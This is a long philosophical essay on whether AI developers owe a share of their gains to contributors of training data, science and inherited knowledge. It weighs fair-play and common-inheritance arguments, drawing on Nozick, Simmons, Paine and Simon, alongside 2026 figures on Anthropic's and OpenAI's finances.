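# Do the builders of advanced AI owe a share of its gains to everyone whose earlier work made it possible?

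## The question and three arguments for a debt

An advanced AI model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, is the joint product of a company and many people who never worked for it. The company raises the money, rents the computers and hires the engineers. Other people created the writing, code and pictures the model learned from, published the research behind its design, and paid the taxes that funded many of the universities where the engineers trained. The profits and shares go to the company and its investors, and some politicians and philosophers hold that this leaves a debt unpaid.

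US Senator Bernie Sanders argues that the public should own half of the largest AI companies because it helped build AI. In philosophy, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they directly helped create it.

Only part of that philosophical case concerns a debt. A debt rests on what people contributed or what others took from them, so it would exist even if those people needed nothing and AI never harmed them.

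### What goes into a model

Most complaints start with training data. *Collective ownership of AI* (Furendal, 2024) describes automatic crawlers that collect text, video, audio, images and music from all over the internet, as well as apps, social media and wearable devices that record people's behaviour. Because raw data are not enough, companies also pay workers to clean and label them and to give feedback on a model's answers.

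The methods behind advanced AI are largely public. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh trace them back to the binary logic of Leibniz and Boole, and until the mid-2010s most notable models came from universities. Models then became much larger and more expensive to train. Furendal cites estimates that Google's first transformer, the 2017 design on which today's language models build, cost about $900 to train, and that Gemini Ultra, Google's flagship model of 2023, cost about $190 million, or $630 million if the team's salaries are included. These are educated guesses, since companies keep the details secret, but the rise in cost is the usual explanation for why industry pulled ahead of the universities.

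Publicly funded science and education supply the laboratories and the skilled workforce. Supply chains running from miners to the electricity grid provide chips and energy. The developer contributes money and skill, and accepts the risk of losses. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It must pay some of its computing bills even if it doesn't use the capacity (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Any account of a debt has to allow for a return on that risk.

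A contributor here is anyone whose work went into a model directly, as training data or research, or indirectly, by sustaining the people who produced it. An important difference among contributors is whether they were paid. Chipmakers, power companies and engineers charged for their work and were paid, while most people who wrote web pages and scientific papers got nothing from the developer. A defender of the companies can argue that the market price settles what is owed to the first group, and that the second group gave their work away. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh dispute even the first claim. They grant that developers pay back through salaries, taxes and purchases, but doubt that miners, teachers or the people who run transport systems get a fair return for what they contribute.

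### Four questions in one

"Do the builders owe a share?" runs together several things that people can answer separately.

The developer is the obvious debtor, but cloud providers, chipmakers, early investors and business customers have also gained from the same earlier work. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh address their case to "technologists", a term they use broadly for anyone with decision-making power over a technology, including investors and policymakers.

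Those who might be owed a share include the authors whose work is in the training set, the taxpayers of the countries that funded the research, and everyone alive. Many of the most important contributors are dead, and anyone who thinks the debt survives them has to say who inherits the claim.

Answers to how much the builders owe range from a modest licence fee to most of the gains. One natural ceiling is the windfall, meaning profit or gain in share value far above what was needed to attract the investment and work behind it. A levy that takes more than the windfall cuts into the reward that got the model built, which may leave less to share.

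A person can have a real duty that nobody has the right to enforce, as with gratitude. Justifying a tax or a compulsory transfer of shares therefore requires showing that someone has the right to enforce the debt, which a voluntary pledge does not require. Some legal duties also do not require payment. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of those its conduct affects and against a stated purpose, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This duty to weigh interests does not specify a sum or a recipient.

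### The three arguments

The argument from fair play:

1. Open science and open publishing form a cooperative scheme, which people keep going at some cost to themselves.
2. AI developers take large benefits from this scheme.
3. Whoever takes the benefits of a cooperative scheme must bear a fair share of its burdens; to do otherwise is free riding.
4. Therefore developers owe the scheme a fair contribution.

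The argument from common inheritance:

1. Much of the value of AI comes from knowledge and technique that earlier generations left behind.
2. That stock belongs to everyone alive.
3. Whoever draws a private income from common property owes the other owners a return.
4. Therefore developers owe everyone alive a share of their gains.

The argument from the social production of knowledge:

1. Many people at once make the knowledge that goes into a model, among them teachers, taxpayers, writers and researchers, so no single maker can claim it.
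2. Everyone who contributes to a joint product should get a fair return from it.
3. Ordinary wages, prices and taxes leave many of these contributors without one.
4. Therefore developers owe those contributors a share of their gains.

Authors mix these arguments. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh present two "tree of knowledge" arguments. One combines fair play with the inherited stock of knowledge, and the other is a version of social production. Furendal applies the common inheritance argument to data, describing it as a commons that private companies have enclosed.

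### Reasons to share that need no debt

If a company had built its model in isolation, using only its own research and writing, all three arguments would fail, or nearly so. There could still be good reasons for the company to share the proceeds, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give four.

The most familiar argument rests on human rights. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of 1948 gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits", and where people cannot get food, health care or schooling without some technology, their claim to it can override the owner's wish to keep exclusive control. That claim ends once their basic needs are met. The duty to meet it falls first on states, and passes to companies when states fail and the companies have the means to help. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that AI is not yet important enough to most people's basic rights for this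 argument to apply widely.

Beneficence, the duty to do good for others, has no such cap. In its moderate form, it requires only that people bring about something extraordinarily good when they can do so with little sacrifice. Building a frontier model costs billions, which a critic may call a large sacrifice by any standard. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the sacrifice should be measured against the size of the benefit, and that by this measure it is small. They admit that some philosophers also consider its absolute size.

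Another argument starts from the luck of birth. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country, and the child did nothing to cause this. If such inequality is unfair, those who hold a powerful technology have a reason to use it to narrow the gap, whoever caused it. Many people accept that the inequality is unfair but deny that it creates a duty for anyone in particular.

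Their remaining reason concerns institutions. The world economy is a system of cooperation with coercive rules, and people cannot opt out of it. On this view, the rules must be justifiable to everyone who lives under them, and they cover the gains from AI like any other gains.

Furendal adds two reasons based on the effects of AI. Automation moves income from labour to capital, and since neither unemployed workers nor the machines that replace them pay income tax, the welfare state loses revenue just as more people need it. Concentrated wealth also gives its owners political influence, through lobbying and the power to move investment elsewhere. Furendal finds the case for collective ownership most convincing when it rests on this danger to democracy. He thinks the data argument shows that companies should compensate people fairly, which a basic income or a capital grant might do without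 changing who owns the companies.

### Why the ground matters

Take an illustrator whose pictures are in the training set, a farmer in Malawi who has never been online, and a translator who has lost work to a chatbot but wrote nothing it was trained on.

Under common inheritance, each of them receives the same sum. Social production favours the illustrator, and on a strict reading may leave the farmer with very little. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh resist that reading because nobody can trace each contribution, so they think the best way to settle the debt is to spread the benefits to all. Fair play might not require paying any of the three, because a developer could do its part by publishing research or paying for schools. The arguments from human rights and the luck of birth favour the farmer, while the argument from job loss favours the translator. Paying all three would not address the worry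 about concentrated power if the same few people still made the decisions.

The arguments also lead to different amounts. A debt for contributions depends on what the contributions were worth, a rights claim on the size of the need, and a claim for job loss on the lost wages. What a company owes when it loses money differs too. If the debt is for the contributions themselves, the company still owes it, just as a failing business still owes its suppliers, but if the debt is for a share of the gains, there is nothing yet to divide. A duty to help at little cost weakens when the helper is short of funds.

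The reason for paying people also matters politically. Furendal observes that people tend to see redistribution as expropriation, and that paying citizens as part-owners avoids this complaint, since an owner who collects a dividend is not taking anyone else's money. This works only if the argument for part-ownership is sound, because needing money or losing a job does not make someone an owner.

### Where the gains go now

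In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $17 billion and had operating expenses of $17.5 billion, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its operating loss was $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the quarter before. The company blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing bought at short notice and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Its profit margin was 15% excluding the donation charges and share-based pay.

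OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is much further from profit. Its revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) puts its operating loss at $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion. That adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. The loss including that pay is at least $13.5 billion. The two companies also count revenue differently, so close comparisons are unreliable.

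Most of the money goes to suppliers. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue, or about $9 billion, on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Zinner notes that some of the firms it paid are also its shareholders and lenders. According to figures in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13 billion in 2025, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft. Employees get salaries and shares. Users gain when prices fall, and price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Users also gain when the service is worth more to them than its price, but company accounts don't record that gain. Governments tax the wages and the suppliers' profits, but a company that makes no taxable profit pays little or no tax on profits itself.

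Investors have done far better than one would expect from the profit figures. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 19, 2026, and they closed that day at $97.17, giving the buyers a paper gain of almost $14 billion. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts the company's value at the close at about $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) puts it at $1.3 trillion. At the closing price, these values imply about 18 billion and 13.4 billion shares, so the two reports most likely counted shares differently. OpenAI was raising money that month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

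There is probably a windfall in share values, at least for people who bought early or received shares as pay, but there is none in profits. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its listing and still held $131 billion. The market now values the company at between nine and twelve times what it had raised. That ratio overstates the windfall, because an investor who backs start-ups with a one-in-ten chance of success needs a tenfold return on the successes to break even on average, and Anthropic's figures leave out the investors who backed the failures. The valuation is also a forecast of profits that nobody has yet earned. On the first day of trading, it fell from $2.01 trillion shortly before noon to about $1.75 trillion by the close.

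A claim to a share of profits would therefore have paid nothing from either company's operations that quarter, while a claim to stock would have been worth a great deal on paper. But if all of Anthropic, at $1.75 trillion, were divided among the 8.2 billion people alive, each would get a one-time sum of about $213.

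## Nozick's public-address example and the duty of fair play

The argument from fair play uses a principle that philosophers first developed to explain why citizens should obey the law. In 1955, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated that when people restrict their liberty by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited from their doing so. Hart held that beneficiaries owe this duty to the people who cooperated, who may be far fewer than everyone alive.

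*Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness* (Arneson 2011) gives the example of farmers in a valley threatened by bandits. The farmers take turns standing guard, and they all take up arms when a sentry raises the alarm. A farmer who never takes a turn but sleeps safely because the others keep watch is free riding.

The American political philosopher John Rawls published a fuller version in 1964, and Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, goes through its conditions. According to Rawls, a person must do their part if:

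1. there is a scheme of social cooperation that is just and benefits its members;
2. the scheme yields its benefits only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates;
3. cooperating requires some sacrifice, or at least some loss of liberty;
4. a person could still enjoy the benefits without cooperating, provided that most others did their part; and
5. this person has accepted the benefits.

Hart required only that a person had benefited from a scheme, whereas Rawls required that they had accepted the benefits, and much of the later debate is about that difference. Simmons thinks some of Rawls's other conditions are unnecessary, such as the condition that the benefits depend on nearly everyone cooperating. Suppose a neighbourhood bans evening lawn-watering to keep up the water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the residents watered. The ban is inefficient, but a resident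 who ignores it still takes advantage of the others. Simmons also doubts that the whole scheme has to be just. On his view, it is enough that each person's share of the burdens matches their share of the benefits.

### Nozick's neighbours

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick attacked the principle with an example in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Some of your neighbours find a public-address system and decide to provide entertainment for the whole neighbourhood. They post a list that assigns one day of the year to each of the 365 adults who live there, including you. On your day you are supposed to play records, read news bulletins and tell amusing stories. By the time your day comes, everyone has done their part for 138 days, and you have sometimes opened your window to listen and enjoyed some music or laughed at a story.

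Nozick thinks you have no obligation to give up your day. You may have known all along that 364 days of entertainment were not worth one day of your time. He gives similar examples. If your neighbours take turns sweeping the street, you don't have to imagine dirt as you walk along it to avoid free riding. Nor can someone throw books into your house and then demand payment for them.

The example refutes the principle as Hart wrote it. Your neighbours have a joint enterprise with rules, they have given up their time and you have benefited, yet you don't seem to owe them a day of your time. So benefiting from other people's sacrifices is not enough to create a duty. The example leaves open whether a duty arises when someone goes out of their way to get the benefit, or when the benefit matters far more than hearing a funny story.

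Nozick thought the principle would fail even if it applied only to people who gain more than they give up. The broadcasts might be worth slightly more to you than the day you give up for them, but other people might enjoy them far more, and it would be odd if you had to do as much as they did. Simmons's rule of proportion avoids this objection, because a listener who gets little from the broadcasts might owe an hour at the microphone, while an enthusiast might owe a day and a half.

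Nozick also applied his conclusion to society as a whole. Long-forgotten people left us languages, institutions and ways of doing things, but he thought this creates no "general floating debt" that today's society can collect. An AI company could quote this in its defence.

### Repairing the principle

Simmons replies that Nozick overlooked the difference between accepting a benefit and receiving it. If a mad doctor kidnaps you and injects you with a drug that makes you stronger and more intelligent, you have received a benefit but haven't accepted it. To accept a benefit, you must either try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly.

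In Simmons's main example, the water in a neighbourhood has turned yellow and tastes bad, so the residents vote to dig a well and pay for it together. A resident called Jones votes against the plan and angrily announces that he wants nothing to do with it. Once the well is finished, he takes water home from it every night. He never consented to the scheme, but he clearly owes his neighbours a contribution.

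Simmons calls well water a "readily available" benefit because Jones gets it only if he fetches it. The broadcasts are an "open" benefit because people can avoid them only by staying indoors with the windows shut. People can also accept open benefits, but only if they know that a cooperative scheme provides them and think them worth the burdens that come with them. Few people meet these conditions for the benefits of government, so Simmons concludes that most citizens have no duty of fair play to obey the law. He thus concedes a great deal to Nozick, and says this may be just the result Nozick wanted.

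Arneson, who has defended the principle since 1982, thinks Simmons concedes too much. The farmer in the valley cannot choose whether to be safe, but he still takes advantage of the sentries by doing nothing, which Arneson calls "passive exploitation". If robbers nearby spring open a cash register and the money lands in your lap, you do wrong by keeping it, even though you never sought it.

To exclude the book-thrower, Arneson limits the principle to goods that providers cannot withhold from people who don't pay. He also agrees with Nozick that if providers could have negotiated first but chose not to, they have given a gift. The organisers of the broadcasts could post a list of names, so presumably they could also have asked the people on it.

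In *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, Klosko (1987) argues that whether people must contribute to a good depends on how badly they need it. He replaces the broadcasts with the defence of a small territory whose neighbours intend to massacre its inhabitants. The residents introduce compulsory military service, and one of them would rather not serve. Few would deny that this resident must do his part, even though he never accepted the benefit. Klosko reaches the same conclusion about limits on driving when air pollution threatens people's lungs, and about water rationing when drought threatens a harvest on which everyone depends.

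Goods like these are "presumptive", meaning that anyone would need them for an acceptable life. They create a duty even for people who never sought them, if they are clearly worth what people must contribute and the scheme shares benefits and burdens fairly. Klosko concedes that a scheme offering only "discretionary" goods, which people could do without, cannot oblige a bystander to contribute, however pleasant the goods are. Once a scheme supplies presumptive goods, its organizers may add some discretionary ones and ask people to help provide those as well.

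### Taking on an industrial scale

AI developers resemble Jones more than the listener at the window. They deliberately collect web pages and choose which ones to train their models on. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, notes that different companies reuse the same collections of public data, such as the web archive Common Crawl. Williams also cites a legal filing in which OpenAI stated that it could not train today's leading models without copyrighted material. The companies tried to get the benefit and succeeded, which meets even Simmons's strict test. Klosko also thinks that people who actively pursue a scheme's benefits owe it something.

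A developer might answer that the price is too high. That defence can work for someone who receives an open benefit and would rather go without it than contribute. It doesn't work for Jones, who could have left the water in the well. He also can't escape his duty by saying he thought the water was free, because he was at the meeting. The comparison is less exact on this point, because developers were at no such meeting and weren't told what they would have to contribute. Still, a company that downloads Wikipedia must know that volunteers write it.

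Arneson's rule about gifts is a more serious obstacle. A newspaper that leaves its articles outside a paywall and a scientist who posts a paper for anyone to read have both chosen not to charge, so perhaps they gave their work away. But few of them could have known, when they published, that anyone would train an AI model on it, and people probably can't waive a claim they have never heard of. Negotiation was also impractical for most of the material because, as Williams observes, nobody can ask everyone who has written on the internet for permission.

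### Science, Wikipedia and the rest of the web

Taking something is free riding only if a cooperative scheme produced it. Simmons thinks a scheme is cooperative only if its members share a plan or purpose and know they are cooperating. Arneson agrees that people who merely happen to benefit others create no duty of fair play, even if the benefits and burdens happen to fall fairly. But he makes an exception for people who would come to see themselves as cooperating once they understood how they affect one another, and says this "latent intention" may be enough.

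Science passes this test fairly easily. The sociologist Robert Merton described a norm of "communalism", under which people who use the pool of knowledge should also contribute to it. Scientists know the norm and take on real burdens to keep the system going, such as reviewing each other's papers. Many draw a salary, but taxpayers then carry part of the burden. Nobody directs the whole enterprise. Williams describes it as a form of "peer production", the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's term for work that people largely choose for themselves and add to a shared stock after others have checked it.

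The norm applies less clearly to companies. Makers of drugs and computer chips have long used published research without sharing their profits with the researchers, and scientists seldom accuse them of cheating. The accusation has more force against AI developers because many of them have taken part in science themselves, by hiring researchers from universities, publishing papers and building on each other's published methods. Google published the transformer design, for example, and its competitors used it. A company that relied on this exchange to catch up and now keeps its own methods secret resembles a farmer who stops standing guard once his own harvest is in. A company that only buys a finished model and sells a service built on it has a weaker connection to the scheme.

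Open-source software has the clearest rules. Under the GNU General Public License, anyone may use, change and pass on a program, but derivative works must carry the same licence. Williams explains that this stops people from taking software out of the commons and keeping their improvements for themselves. Wikipedia's licence has a similar share-alike condition. People who contribute on these terms know that they are part of a joint enterprise, and they have told users what to do in return.

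Even so, it is unsettled whether a model trained on such material counts as a derivative work. If it doesn't, a developer may comply with the licence and still defeat its purpose. The contributors would then have a complaint under the duty of fair play, even if they had none in law. Many other programmers chose permissive licences that let companies use their code in closed products. They can't easily call a company a free rider for doing what they expressly allowed.

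Most ordinary web pages are not part of any cooperative scheme. People write hotel reviews to help or warn strangers, argue on forums to win, and describe shoes to sell them. Together they have produced an enormous amount of training text, but only as a side effect, much like the books that Nozick's neighbour throws into other people's houses for exercise.

Latent intention doesn't help much here. Some of these writers might be glad to learn they had helped to build an AI model. Others would want payment or the removal of their work, and neither demand suggests that they saw themselves as cooperating. They may still have a claim under copyright, as in the $1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement over books, but that isn't a claim of fair play.

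So the principle covers science and the deliberately shared parts of the web, but it leaves out a large part of what goes into a model.

### The tree of knowledge

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base their first "tree of knowledge" argument on science, where there is a good case that a cooperative scheme exists. The tree is the stock of ideas, theories, data and methods that people have accumulated over thousands of years. In their view, anyone who uses and adds to it takes part in a practice that spans generations and serves a common purpose, which Francis Bacon described in 1605 as "the relief of man's estate". Participants benefit because others follow the norm of communalism, so they have a responsibility to follow it too, at a minimum by sharing ideas that could benefit humanity.

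Gabriel and Kasirzadeh anticipate Nozick's objection and reply first that knowledge is the product of a huge collective effort, much of it publicly funded, which calls for some return. This reply is not convincing on its own, because the neighbours with the public-address system also made an effort, and the example would work just as well with a million of them.

Their better reply is that developers use public knowledge on an industrial scale and turn it into commercial value, rather than benefiting passively. The public-address example therefore does not apply to them, for the same reason that it does not apply to Jones.

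Another objection is that nobody chooses to be born into a world full of scientific knowledge. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that this mainly casts doubt on the use of force, and that philosophers disagree much less about what people who benefit from a practice owe as a matter of reciprocity. Simmons would not accept this, since he sees little difference between being born into a scheme and having one built up around you. But the objection is stronger for individuals than for companies. An engineer may have learned calculus at school without choosing to, whereas the founders of an AI company decided to enter the field and build on its published results.

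Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also say that Nozick's argument is specifically about duties that others may enforce, but Nozick went further and denied that you have any obligation to take your turn at the microphone. Anyone who thinks developers have even an unenforceable duty of fair play must therefore explain how developers differ from the listener at the window. The best explanation available is that developers actively take the benefits.

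### Defectors from the commons

Knowledge is a non-rival good, so when a developer trains on a scientific paper, everyone else can still read it. This raises the question of what the developer has done wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the usual answer that free riding can be unfair without being harmful, because free riders claim a privilege for themselves while relying on others not to claim it.

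On its own, that answer implies that almost everyone who reads Wikipedia owes something to the volunteers who write it. Almost all readers use it without contributing, and the volunteers don't mind, because they write it for readers. Critics of the AI companies need to show what sets a developer apart from a schoolchild using Wikipedia for homework.

Williams tries to do this through a comparison with English history. Between about 1600 and 1800, landowners enclosed common land where villagers had rights to graze animals, farm on a small scale and gather firewood. Williams sides with the historians who call this theft, but grants that the villagers were already desperately poor and that some communities agreed to enclosure.

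On this account, a commons needs protection from "defectors", who take its wealth for private gain, and from "incompetents", whose participation does more harm than good. Williams calls AI companies "incomparable defectors". They hope for revenues in the trillions of dollars, while the people who built the commons can currently expect a few billion at most. The comparison is uneven, because it sets what companies hope for against what contributors can expect under present arrangements. Revenue is also not the same as gain, since OpenAI has made losses despite its revenue.

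Villagers who lost their pasture could no longer graze their animals, whereas scientists can still use every paper that a developer has copied. Williams accepts that, on a narrow view, AI leaves the existing commons untouched. The comparison depends more on what happens to the people who maintain the commons. Users of AI tools have flooded open-source projects with poor contributions, and Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions written with the help of language models. Williams also cites a count of more than ten thousand untrustworthy biomedical articles published in 2025. Editors and reviewers must sort through this material, and Williams fears that many will lose their enthusiasm for the work.

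The complaint about flooding journals with bad submissions is better than the one about copying, and it works even for philosophers who think free riding is unfair only if it does some harm. Arneson, unlike Simmons, holds that breaking a scheme's rules is not unfair if following them would benefit nobody. Reading or copying a finished paper puts no further burden on its author, but bad submissions add to other people's share of the work, which is the kind of harm Arneson has in mind. The companies are only partly to blame, because their customers send the submissions. But the companies profit from the tools and could help pay for the extra checking.

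Williams concedes that AI gives something back, including "a staggering array of cutting-edge mathematical results". On a friendlier view, AI companies are like fertiliser companies, selling a product that makes land more productive. Williams answers that most scholarship is not done for profit, while those selling AI are trying to make fortunes.

Fair play is about whether people do their part, whatever their reasons. If Jones repaired the well because he wanted to sell more water, he would still have done his part. A company that publishes new proofs has contributed to mathematics as Merton's norm requires, and any account of what it owes should subtract that contribution. The remainder depends on how much the company has taken, how much it keeps secret and how much extra work its products cause.

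### What doing one's part would require

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh open their essay with two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. The forceps might have saved mothers and children who died during that time. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent without paying royalties.

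Volvo is a good model of a company doing its part in a practice of shared knowledge. It gave up the royalties on the seat belt but continued to sell cars for profit, and it didn't send money to everyone in the world. If the duty of fair play requires something similar of AI developers, they could fulfill it by publishing their research.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think this will not always be enough. Some AI research could help people cause serious harm, so a developer may have good reason to keep it private and could provide useful tools or services instead. Even when publication is safe, they argue, a developer makes a richer contribution by reinvesting some of its returns in the education, health and well-being of the people who will keep science going. They mention "lost Einsteins", people who would have made important inventions if they had grown up with the means to do so.

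This is a reasonable argument for spending on schools and clinics, including in poor countries, but a weaker one for paying everyone. The spending is meant to support future knowledge, and a programme for talented children might do that better than a cheque to every adult. Hart's duty is also owed to people who have cooperated, while many of those who would benefit from the spending have not yet contributed anything. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh can say that a participant should support the practice as a whole, but then the developer's duty is to keep the practice healthy, and nobody in particular can demand a payment.

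The amount is a further problem for anyone who wants a share of the profits. On Simmons's rule of proportion, a developer owes

developer's contribution = cost of the scheme × (developer's benefit ÷ everyone's benefit).

Suppose, with invented figures, that maintaining the shared stock of knowledge costs $200 billion a year and that one developer receives 2% of the benefits. Under fair play, it owes $4 billion a year. If its profits rise, it may be receiving a larger share of the benefits, in which case it should pay more. A tax on profits could be a practical way to collect the money. But all the beneficiaries together owe $200 billion, so no single company can owe more than that, even if its gains run to trillions. Fair play divides the costs of a scheme among those who benefit from it, and places no requirements on what they do with any gains left over once they have paid.

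A company that loses money would still owe its part. If Jones bottled the well water for sale and his business failed, he would still have to help pay for the well, because he took the water.

Whether anyone may force the company to pay is a separate question. Arneson thinks any moral obligation may in principle be enforced, provided the penalty is proportionate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more demanding view, on which someone's unreasonable behavior does not by itself give others the right to use force. They must also show that the good is important enough and that people are unlikely to produce it without compulsion.

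Medical research, which governments already fund through taxes, could pass that test, but an archive of old forum arguments probably could not. A government could therefore use fair play to justify a levy on AI developers for the ongoing cost of science, alongside the taxes that other beneficiaries pay. The same argument could justify taking half of a company's stock only if the company's fair share of that cost were worth that much.

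Some people will feel that Jones owes more than this. If he gets rich by selling water from a well his neighbours dug, they may want a share of his takings as well as his contribution to repairs. They would have a good case if they could show that the water belonged to them.

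## Simon's 90 percent and the claim to inherited knowledge

People who argue from common inheritance think the water did belong to the neighbours, and to everyone else alive. Their argument began more than two hundred years ago as an argument about land.

### Paine's ground-rent

The radical pamphleteer Thomas Paine, in *Agrarian Justice* (1797), started from the claim that the earth in its natural state was the common property of the human race. Farmers then improved the land, and because nobody could separate the improvement from the soil, they ended up owning both. Paine thought they should keep their farms and the value of the improvement, but pay everyone else a "ground-rent" for the unimproved land.

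Paine worked out the payments for England. William Pitt, the prime minister, had estimated the nation's capital at £1,300 million, and Paine assumed that all of it was inherited every thirty years, or about £43.3 million a year. He would take a tenth of this, and a further tenth of whatever went to distant relatives or strangers, raising about £5.7 million a year in a country of 7.5 million people. Everyone would get £15 on turning 21 and £10 a year from the age of fifty, and the remainder would support younger people who were blind or lame. Rich and poor would receive the same amount because Paine saw the money as compensation for a lost inheritance, not as charity.

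Paine gave little argument for the figure of a tenth, though it fits his remark that cultivation had made the earth ten times as valuable. But Pitt's £1,300 million also included personal property, which nobody inherits from nature. Paine argued separately that personal property is "the effect of society". A man alone on an island, or even a continent, cannot become rich, so whatever anyone accumulates beyond what his own hands produce comes from living among other people, and he owes part of it back. Paine didn't work out how large a part, and applied the same tenth.

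Later writers who claim a share of inherited knowledge are closer to this passage than to Paine's argument for a ground-rent. Paine might not have fully agreed with them. He thought equal ownership of things people had made was impossible, because everyone would have to have contributed in the same proportion.

### Nine parts in ten

In Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), a man named West finds himself in a future society that provides for everyone, including people too disabled to work. He asks how those who produce nothing can claim a share by right. His host, Dr Leete, replies that inherited knowledge and machinery outweigh workers' own contribution to the value of their output by "nine parts to one". He says disabled people are joint heirs to that inheritance, so leaving them out is robbery. Leete offers no calculation for the ratio.

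Herbert Simon, an economist who was also one of the founders of AI research, arrived at the same ratio in 2000. He was replying to an essay in Boston Review (2000) by the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, who advocates a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. Simon's reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Average incomes in rich countries are far higher than in poor ones, and laziness doesn't explain the difference.
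2. Rich countries have more resources per person. The most important is "social capital", by which Simon mostly means stored knowledge, including technology and the skills of running organisations and governments.
3. People get access to social capital largely by belonging to a society and dealing with its other members, so society as a whole should count as its owner.
4. The income gap is so large that social capital must produce at least about 90% of income in places like the United States and north-western Europe.

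Simon gives no income figures for the last step, but it is easy to fill in. Suppose a worker in a rich country earns $40,000 and an equally hard-working person in a poor country earns $4,000. Then

part of income due to social capital = 1 − (4,000 ÷ 40,000) = 90%.

Simon concluded that there was a moral case for a flat income tax of 90%, to return the wealth to "its real owners". He suggested that 70% would be enough for the United States. Half of the revenue would pay for all existing government programmes, and the other half would give every inhabitant about $8,000 a year. Those figures imply an average income of about $23,000 per person, of which people would keep about $6,900 after tax. Simon thought this generous, because by his "rough guess" they had earned only a third of it.

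Simon wasn't convinced that people would work less. The behaviour of two-income families suggested to him that people care more about how their income compares with other people's than about their real pay after tax. But he said experiments and observation should settle the matter.

In *Unjust Deserts*, Alperovitz and Daly (2008) estimate that up to 90% of current output comes from inherited knowledge. They rely on research into economic growth, which Daly summarises in *The Rich Are Hogging Our Common Inheritance*. In 1957 the economist Robert Solow calculated that increases in labour and capital explained only a small part of the growth in productivity between 1909 and 1949. He attributed the rest, nearly 90%, to "technical change in the broadest sense". Another economist, William Baumol, credited innovation since 1870 with nearly 90% of current GDP.

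Solow was explaining growth over forty years, Baumol was comparing the present with the past, and Simon was comparing countries at one moment, so their figures do not independently confirm one another. Solow's 90% is also a remainder, so it includes anything his measures of labour and capital missed.

Simon's comparison is a particularly poor guide to what AI developers take from science. A researcher in Malawi with an internet connection can read the same papers as one in California, so published papers can't explain much of the difference in their incomes. Schools, equipment and well-run institutions probably explain more. The comparison also leaves out what rich and poor countries both inherited, such as writing and arithmetic. Including that shared inheritance would raise the figure above 90%.

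Simon's figure is also hard to use in support of a debt to the whole world, because his $8,000 goes to inhabitants of the United States. He set aside the question of justice between countries, adding only that rich ones could help poor ones cheaply by exporting knowledge. Jeremy Lent's *Most of the world's wealth belongs to all of us* (2026) makes the wider claim and cites the concentration of wealth through AI as one reason for urgency.

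### Shares that add up to 190%

Simon estimates that 90% of income would disappear without social capital. He then treats that 90% as society's share of income, which is a different thing.

To see why, apply the same method to labour. Say that a country produces 100 units of output, that it would produce 10 without its inherited knowledge, and that it would produce nothing if nobody worked:

- loss without knowledge = 100 − 10 = 90
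- loss without labour = 100 − 0 = 100

If these losses determined the shares owed, the shares for knowledge and labour would add up to 190% of what the country produces. Adding electricity or food would raise the total further.

John Stuart Mill had already explained the mistake in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), in a discussion of labour and nature. He wrote that when a result requires two things, it is meaningless to say how much of it each produces. He compared this to asking which half of a pair of scissors does more of the cutting, or whether five or six contributes more to their product, thirty.

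Some rules do make the shares add up to 100%, such as the Shapley value, which would give knowledge 45% and labour 55% in this example. But somebody has to choose the rule, and Simon's comparison of countries can't show which one is fair.

In an interview that Lardner published as *Unjust Deserts*, Daly gives another argument that inherited knowledge matters more than individuals. Without Bill Gates, he says, the world would still have had personal computers and the software for them, but without the knowledge that Gates built on, people would be counting on their fingers. This comparison is lopsided because it weighs the loss of one person against the loss of thousands of years of learning. Without any programmers, there would have been no software either. And without the programming language BASIC, Gates could probably have used a different one.

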